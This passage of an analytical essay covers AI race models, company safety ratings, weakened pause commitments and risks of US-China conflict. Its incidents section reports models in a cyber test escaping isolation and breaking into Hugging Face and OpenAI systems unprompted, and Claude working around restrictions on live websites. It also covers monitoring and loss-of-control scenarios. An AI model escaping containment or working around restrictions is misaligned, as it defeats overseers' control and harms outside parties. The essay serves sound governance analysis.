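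Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the overall risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster, both sides use it. Between 17% and 20%, only the leader does. Above 20%, neither does. A safety improvement that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both sides to use it. Large enough improvements still help, so this isn't an argument against safety research, but a project can't assume that a safety advance will be used only to reduce risk.

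Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model through a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how reliably the better-performing side wins. As decisiveness grows without limit, their formula becomes the one derived above, s = min(1, Δ/e), which is a check on the original result. When a race is less decisive, cutting corners on safety gives a smaller advantage, and both sides are usually more careful.

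Luck also changes how sharing information affects safety. In one of their examples, where enmity is 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy in highly decisive races but safer in less decisive ones. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. As the path to a bomb became clearer, they stopped publishing and governments took more risks. AGI research may follow the same course, with openness helping most while nobody is sure what will work.

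In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give another argument for openness. They find that two profit-seeking firms can restrain each other without any agreement if the risk of disaster is high enough. Each slows down because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because one could build a large lead before the other noticed. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot respond to each other over time, so the model leaves out this benefit of openness.

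Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, examine how habits spread when developers copy whatever seems to pay best. Development takes many rounds, each with a small reward, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe developers move faster but may suffer a setback that costs them everything they have gained. If the prize is far away, the small rewards matter more and safe developers do well. If it is close, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback. When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, there are three possibilities:

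- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and the developers are better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, they choose safety without being told to.

According to Han and colleagues, regulation helps only in the middle range and could reduce benefits in the lowest range. They measure benefit by what developers gain, so the 33% threshold can't be used to decide how much extinction risk the public should accept. Their result about timing is more useful here. If it is right, developers who behaved well when AGI seemed decades away may stop doing so when they think it is two years away, even if their goals have not changed.

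### Does safety sell, and will there be one winner?

In all these models, precautions slow a team down and bring it no customers. But few businesses want an AI that deletes their files or leaks their secrets, so a safer product may sell better. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a version of this effect, in which unsafe developers risk being found out and then earning nothing from their product because nobody adopts it.

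The market rewards only some kinds of safety, however. Customers will pay for reliability because they suffer when a product fails. They have less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that someone else might use the same model to cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about harms to third parties. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that users may demand more or less safety depending on how companies choose to make money. For example, banks will probably demand more security from a developer than teenagers who use a companion chatbot will.

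Competition can even slow deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the prospect of being first can tempt firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait and learn from a rival's experiments without having to run their own. Waiting could make some releases safer, but only if the rival's mistakes are small enough to learn from.

The assumption of a single winner looks doubtful too. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, and the leader changes often. If that continues up to AGI and beyond, teams will lose less by coming second, so enmity will be lower and they will have more room to take precautions. The assumption may still hold if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a lead of a few months could then become too large to close.

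Having several winners also creates a problem that the original model leaves out, because the safety of every project that deploys AGI then matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, and find that this makes the race more dangerous. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care, and the side more likely to cut corners adds to the risk whether or not it wins.

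Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two causes of racing. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for others. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three competing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

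Those figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario, and sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose to race at that speed. He also finds that removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The contest looks less important if he removes the other cause first, but in his model a world with no single prize would still be much safer.

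He says one way to get there is for every lab to publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, open-source releases come late, leave things out, and give the discoveries to foreign rivals. Even this remedy depends on trust, because a lab that expected others to hold back their best work would have a reason to do the same.

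## Do projects with ethical goals act more safely?

In race models, rivalry can make a well-meaning project cut corners, but the models don't measure how often this happens. Few researchers have compared the safety practices of projects with different goals, and only Fitzgerald and colleagues have done so systematically. Their 2020 survey also recorded how much each project engaged with AGI safety.

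### Goals and safety in the 2020 survey

The researchers called a project active on safety if it had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, moderate if it acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts, and dismissive if it argued that the concerns were misguided. Of the 72 projects, 18 were active, 12 moderate and 4 dismissive. The researchers found too little public information to classify the other 38. They counted the 30 active and moderate projects (42% of the total) as engaged. In the table, "purely" means that a project stated only that goal or belonged to only that type of institution.

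| Group | Projects | Engaged on safety | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purely humanitarian | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Purely intellectualist | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Goal unspecified | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Purely corporate | 42 | 19 | 45% |
| Purely academic | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Purely non-profit | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Humanitarian projects are ahead of intellectualist ones by 19 percentage points, but the groups are so small that the gap could easily be due to chance. If goals made no difference, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still appear about 46% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The figure for the gap between corporate and academic projects is about 76%. If the coders had judged two humanitarian projects and one intellectualist project differently, both of those groups would have been at 45%. A study would need about 110 projects in each group to have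 a good chance of detecting a real 19-point difference, and the survey found only 72 projects worldwide.

A project could also count as "engaged" just by acknowledging the issue, as 12 of the 30 engaged projects had. Susaro, a small British company with ecocentric goals, counts as engaged although it thought the dangers implausible if people built AGI correctly. The researchers judged both engagement and goals from public statements, so a team that likes to explain itself in public could score well on both without being more careful, and a team that worked on safety in private would look negligent.

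Goals and institutions overlap too, since most academic projects had intellectualist goals. The researchers describe a cluster of these projects that pursued AGI with little regard for safety. Some of those projects were modelling one part of human thought and had no product to release, so their developers may have seen less to worry about. The survey can't separate the effect of a project's goal from that of how close the project was to building something dangerous.

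### What outside raters measure now

Today's developers publish far more about safety than the projects of 2020 did, and outside groups grade them on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best against fixed standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, and then averaged the domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

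The table lists each company's results beside its stated goals. The earlier comparison of goals did not include Mistral, a French developer.

| Developer | Stated goal | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Humanitarian | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Humanitarian | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Humanitarian, intellectualist | 2.01 | C | C | D |
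| Meta | Humanitarian | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | Humanitarian | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | Humanitarian, profit | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Intellectualist | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Intellectualist | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not classified | 0.33 | F | F | F |

(One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

This ranking seems to support the idea that projects with ethical goals act more safely. All six companies with a humanitarian goal rank above the two with a purely intellectualist one, xAI and DeepSeek. A random ranking would produce this result one time in 28. The pattern also holds within each country, since xAI ranks last among the American companies and DeepSeek ranks last among the Chinese ones.

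The pattern is new, however. In the previous edition, from winter 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Neither company changed its stated goal much in the next six months, so something else must have changed their ranks. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and reviewers criticised it for gaps in its testing and for reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. Meta published a fuller safety framework. The scores of the humanitarian companies also range from 0.87 to 2.66, while only 0.22 points separate the lowest of them from xAI. A humanitarian goal is therefore a weak predictor of a company's score.

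SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies more narrowly, on their frontier safety frameworks. These are the documents in which companies set out what dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from older industries where accidents can be severe. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

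SaferAI's ratings and the index agree on the top two places, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the safety-frameworks domain. The index also reflects the views of its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence. Two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence before it is safe.

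Neither rating measures how often a company's models cause harm. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. They do show that even the best-rated companies leave safety work undone. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people do serious harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

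### Commitments that depend on rivals

A safety framework matters most when keeping to it would cost a company its place in the race. Several companies have written that situation into their rules. In a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers what to do if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI had rigorously confirmed this, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would have to meet three conditions:

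- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents few attacks and may drive away legitimate users. The third condition also prevents two developers from repeatedly using the clause to become less careful than each other.

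But it sets a very low floor, since OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. The first condition is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose a careless rival creates a 10% risk of some disaster, and five other developers each relax their safeguards and add one percentage point. Each could call its own contribution too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk to 15%. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met. A group of its senior staff recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

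Google DeepMind has taken a similar position. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind has since in effect dropped the commitments to pause in earlier versions, and Meta has also backed away from its own. One reviewer concluded that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

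Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because it had promised the most. The company has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy many times, and the main steps on pausing are these:

- September 2023: in the first version, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI.
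- October 2024: it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.
- February 2026: in version 3.0, it gave up the promise to pause on its own. One of the index's reviewers describes the replacement as "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors.
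- July 2026: version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Every developer can make some version of this "better us than them" argument. The most critical reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That is hard to prove, because OpenAI's clause came first, but if the best-rated company finds a rule too burdensome to keep, the others are unlikely to keep it.

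Later in the year, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. In October it said it would publish a separate policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that day, argued that how dangerous AI becomes is largely up to its developers and society. A company can thus weaken a promise and still show restraint, but outsiders then have less warning of when it will stop.

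OpenAI's framework, which required it to halt development of any model with "Critical" abilities until it had worked out adequate safeguards, was tested in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run after concluding that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

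OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping. But in 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, and it was still rewriting the rules when Astra reached that level. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". So it was deciding what counted as safe enough while it had a finished model waiting, which is when the commercial pressure to be lenient is greatest.

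### The incidents and resignations of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July was the most serious incident a developer disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

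OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Only after the attack did OpenAI begin to require monitoring for its most capable training runs. The monitoring system checks every piece of text a model produces and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power the work needs. This is an actual figure for one precaution, whereas in the race models the modeller chooses how much precautions slow a team down.

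Anthropic disclosed problems of its own on 9 October. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal tests. A few days later, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from both companies about their safety incidents.

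These incidents are evidence that a humanitarian goal doesn't make a company good at controlling its models or predicting what they can do. They aren't evidence that the goal is insincere, since neither company wanted them to happen. Such a goal also doesn't give a company control over its customers. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link to an attack on a school in Minab that killed many civilians during the US campaign against Iran. When reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in one such strike, he said he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

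Some safety staff concluded that their employers were not living up to their goals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

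The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed dangerous abilities, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The missing monitoring suggests that some of the team's work was not getting done, although a company can dissolve a team and have the same people continue its work on other teams.

Resignations are useful evidence because the people who leave have seen how decisions are made and often give up a lot of money. But they are a selective sample, since the thousands of employees who stay rarely explain why. A person who left because of a clash with a manager may also sincerely describe it as a matter of principle. Robinson's complaint is more directly about how OpenAI works than Coxon's is about how Anthropic works, because Coxon objected to both companies and to what they are building.

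A company's lobbying can also conflict with its stated goals. In October, a draft safety bill written by Anthropic leaked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they believed the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the bill. The Future of Life Institute has a similar complaint about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and asks both to align their positions on legislation with their stated commitments to safety.

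### More openness, more bad news

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies themselves, so incident counts are misleading. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year. One detects 16 and publishes them all. The other monitors less, detects five and publishes one. The first developer is more careful and more honest, but it appears to have 16 times as many problems. OpenAI's new monitoring should reveal incidents it would previously have missed, so its published total could rise even as its models become safer.

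Totals are also hard to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic run more agents, on more capable models, than most of their rivals, and nobody publishes the number of incidents per million tasks. Incidents that affect an outsider are a better basis for comparison, because the victim can report them even if the developer does not. For this reason, the Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence against OpenAI than the company's total number of incidents.

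Resignations have the same bias, because safety staff can't resign from a company that has none. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published their whistleblowing policies. Employees are more likely to complain if they know how to and expect to be protected.

The safety ratings have the opposite bias, because raters give low marks to companies that disclose little. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and it can't check most of what companies do disclose. Information sharing is one of its six domains, and Anthropic earned its best grade there. Judging by the letter grades in the other five domains, the top four companies would stay in the same order without it, but openness affects those grades too. For example,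 DeepSeek has published no safety framework, and one reviewer found "not much to evaluate" about its governance. Its F may reflect careless work, careful work it hasn't disclosed, or both.

### What predicts safety better than a stated goal?

Published safety frameworks offer one way to compare the effect of a company's goal with other influences, because it is easy to check which companies have one. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve companies that have published them. Six of the twelve are among the eleven leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

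| | Developers | With a published framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian goal | 7 | 5 |
| Other goal | 4 | 1 |
| American or American-owned | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese | 4 | 0 |

A humanitarian goal somewhat predicts whether a company has a framework, but the company's country is a better predictor. The other six companies on METR's list include Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver, none of which is known for a mission to build AGI for humanity. They published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, where companies promised governments that they would. That pressure worked on companies with very different goals.

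Law has a similar effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. Chinese companies publish less about their own safety plans, but the state requires them to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that such rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The 2026 edition attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. But regulation alone does not guarantee a high rating. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

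Size affects safety mainly for very small projects. The tiny ventures in the 2020 survey could hardly have run a safety team or paid for round-the-clock monitoring. Among large companies, money does not determine the safety ranking. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all enormous, but their AI developers score 2.01, 1.32 and 0.87.

The effect of competitive position is harder to assess. The three companies at the top of the index also make the most capable models. They are close rivals, so none has the comfortable margin that, in the original race model, lets a leader take more precautions. A simpler explanation for their ratings is that more capable models need stronger safeguards and attract more scrutiny. Meta has also improved its rating while trailing the leaders, which would be unlikely if it were neglecting safety to catch up.

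Competition explains the changes in companies' promises better than their goals do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still say they want AGI to benefit people, yet all four have weakened their commitments to pause, and some make those commitments depend on what competitors do. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with a lasting one.

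A humanitarian goal is therefore weak evidence that a company will make safety promises and explain them in public. It is even weaker evidence that the company will keep those promises when a rival is about to overtake it, partly because nearly all the leading developers state such a goal. A more specific goal may be no more informative. Safe Superintelligence's name and founding statement commit it to safety more strongly than any other developer's, but it has published no safety framework and the index does not grade it, so outsiders have almost no way to tell whether it is more careful than the others.

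## How could rival goals lead to conflict between or within states?

Governments have the same trouble judging foreign AGI projects that outsiders have judging Safe Superintelligence. They can see data centres, chip purchases and public statements, but not how careful a project is or what its owners would do with a working AGI. A company that expects the worst of a rival can work faster or complain to its government. A state in the same position can also cut off the rival's supplies, steal its research or attack it.

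### Why reassurance is hard

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. It is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, as with AGI. A data centre that trains a model to design medicines could also train one to break into power grids, and a single general model might do both. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To check what a rival was doing, a state would have to look deep into the rival's military and economic secrets.

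An AGI project's humanitarian mission does little to reassure a foreign government, which has no reason to trust it. In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

TIME's *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a round of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI and world politics, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI work. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where companies make the world's most advanced chips. States that fall behind in the game regularly end up in direct military conflict, according to research cited in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024).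 The game is evidence of what informed people expect, but not of what the Chinese government would do.

### Could the first to build AGI dominate everyone else?

Coming second in a race to AGI would be much less frightening if AGI could not give its owner power over everyone else. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, doubts that AGI could give its owner such power, because of nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made the American economy ten times larger, invading North Korea would still put cities at risk.

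AGI's owner could escape this only if the AGI helped it either destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or block nearly all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation it could never rehearse. If the attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance of all of them working would be only about 37%. A country that feared a perfect missile shield could add decoys, or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

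Fearon expects AGI to affect smaller wars. An early user might seize disputed territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, or temporarily cripple an enemy's communications. Such an advantage could be enough to start a war over Taiwan, even if it didn't lead to world domination. He worries more about individuals and small groups, who could use AGI to make biological weapons or spread so much distrust that a society could no longer act together.

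*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Nobody can prove a limit to what such a system could do. But this ignorance is also a reason to doubt that the system would succeed, and a government would need great confidence in it to attack a nuclear power.

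Mistaken beliefs about AGI could also lead to war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, even if they are wrong. A government might attack if it wrongly believed that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Leaders may not go that far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that the United States and China are unlikely to fight a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. However, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders might take that risk again if they could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

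### The case for a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that superintelligence would give whoever had it "complete dominance" over those without it. If so, it matters a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first. Amodei makes the same argument for a coalition of democracies.

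Aschenbrenner also argued that a "healthy lead" improves safety because it gives the leader room to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. A country 12 months ahead could spend six of them on alignment and still finish first, while a country level with its rival could fall behind if it paused for even a week. In the race model, too, a larger lead allows more precautions. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would use its lead to set up an international safety regime.

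Sarah Kreps wants AGI soon for a different reason. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period beforehand in which states have to guess at each other's abilities and may guess wrong, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage answers that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, which competitors have reason to avoid.

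Aschenbrenner's safety argument is weakest where it assumes that the leader will choose to use its lead to work on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. The argument also requires that China not attack before the United States finishes. Aschenbrenner had a financial interest too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that soon after publishing the essay he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. This does not refute his argument, and he may have invested that way because he believed it.

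### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the racing side's assumptions and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion:

1. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this.
2. A government that knows this will see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, so it has a reason to attack before the project succeeds.
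3. The advantage can be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. Very fast improvement is also when developers are most likely to lose control, and losing control of a system stronger than every army would be catastrophic.
4. If the project survives both dangers, the few people who control the system could overpower their own country as well. A race to protect democracy could therefore end it.
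5. States that put survival first should therefore prefer that nobody races.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could avoid the risk of attack, and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The state might keep its progress secret, but a project this large is hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to take time for safety. Spying makes the leader's position worse, because rivals who can steal the research keep up, and those who can't have more reason to attack.

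The argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who made these assumptions. It is weaker against the view that a government should seek a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman say is dominant in American politics. A government with this view may expect AI to bring growth and better weapons without making the country invincible.

Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting choice as a "trust dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs (the usual row-first order would reverse the two uneven results in their own table, but this version follows their explanation):

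| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. A's expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if it races. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, so A needs to be only about 11% confident that B will hold back.

That low figure depends on A valuing a lone win at only 2. If A values it at 9, it needs 50% confidence. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. A state might value winning alone that highly if it wants to dominate its rivals, or if it sincerely believes its victory would save the world from tyranny. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

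Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could choose to risk human extinction. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. They will build it because that seems less risky. If better information cut their estimate of China's chances to 5%, they would hold back.

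### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could keep the peace. A state is in danger whenever a rival builds superintelligence alone, because the rival could lose control of it and put everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate the others. They therefore expect states to sabotage any such project. The sabotage might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate as far as missile strikes on data centres. Because states would expect this response, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

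The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a humanitarian project that came close to superintelligence would be as much of a target as a military one.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but developers automate their research gradually, so no single day's progress obviously justifies a strike. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies two assumptions behind any plan for mutual sabotage, that states can detect dangerous progress and that stopping it at that point would prevent superintelligence.

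*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the state making the threat must have both the ability and the will to carry it out. If a state has an 80% chance of noticing a project in time, an 80% chance of being willing to act and an 80% chance of succeeding, it will stop only about 51% of projects. Some governments would accept those odds of being stopped. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, in which case the state would have to keep attacking.

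Hendrycks and Khoja answer some of these critics in an AI Frontiers essay that highlights "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs with no human involvement. Wildeford and Delaney had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja still regard recursion as the most plausible way for one country to pull ahead. Recursion would also be a clearer threshold than "superintelligence", but it would be hard to detect from outside because the change would happen in software on computers that were already running. OpenAI's stated goal of an automated AI researcher is a step towards that threshold, so a foreign government might have to decide how seriously to take a company's announcement.

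Defending against sabotage can revive the security dilemma. Mueller lists three ways to discourage an attack: protect the project, threaten retaliation, or reassure the rival. A state that moves its data centres underground may only want to protect them, but to a rival it looks like it is preparing to seek dominance. Threats of retaliation are weak against covert attacks because the victim may not know who attacked it, or whether its training run simply failed. MAIM may therefore be better at describing what frightened states would be tempted to do than at keeping them calm.

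### Is there a race between the United States and China?

These arguments mostly assume that the two countries are in a race. Researchers have disputed this for years, and some warn that talk of a race could cause one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that either race rhetoric or an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. The same year, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report of a workshop on cooperation between great powers, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues criticised the American habit of describing China as one closed entity with a single AI drive.

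Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, calling the race to superintelligence "the most dangerous fiction". He writes that the story of China racing for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Transformer, a publication about AI, gives examples. In 2017, Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would let China take the lead. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he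 co-wrote the paper on MAIM, which warned that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage.

Transformer also looks at what Beijing is doing. The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state effort would probably require. (The article's author wrote a forthcoming paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

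The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view and sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. China's leading developers say they want AGI. Transformer notes that they spend a fraction of what Western labs do, but their lower spending is weak evidence about their intentions, because American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022.

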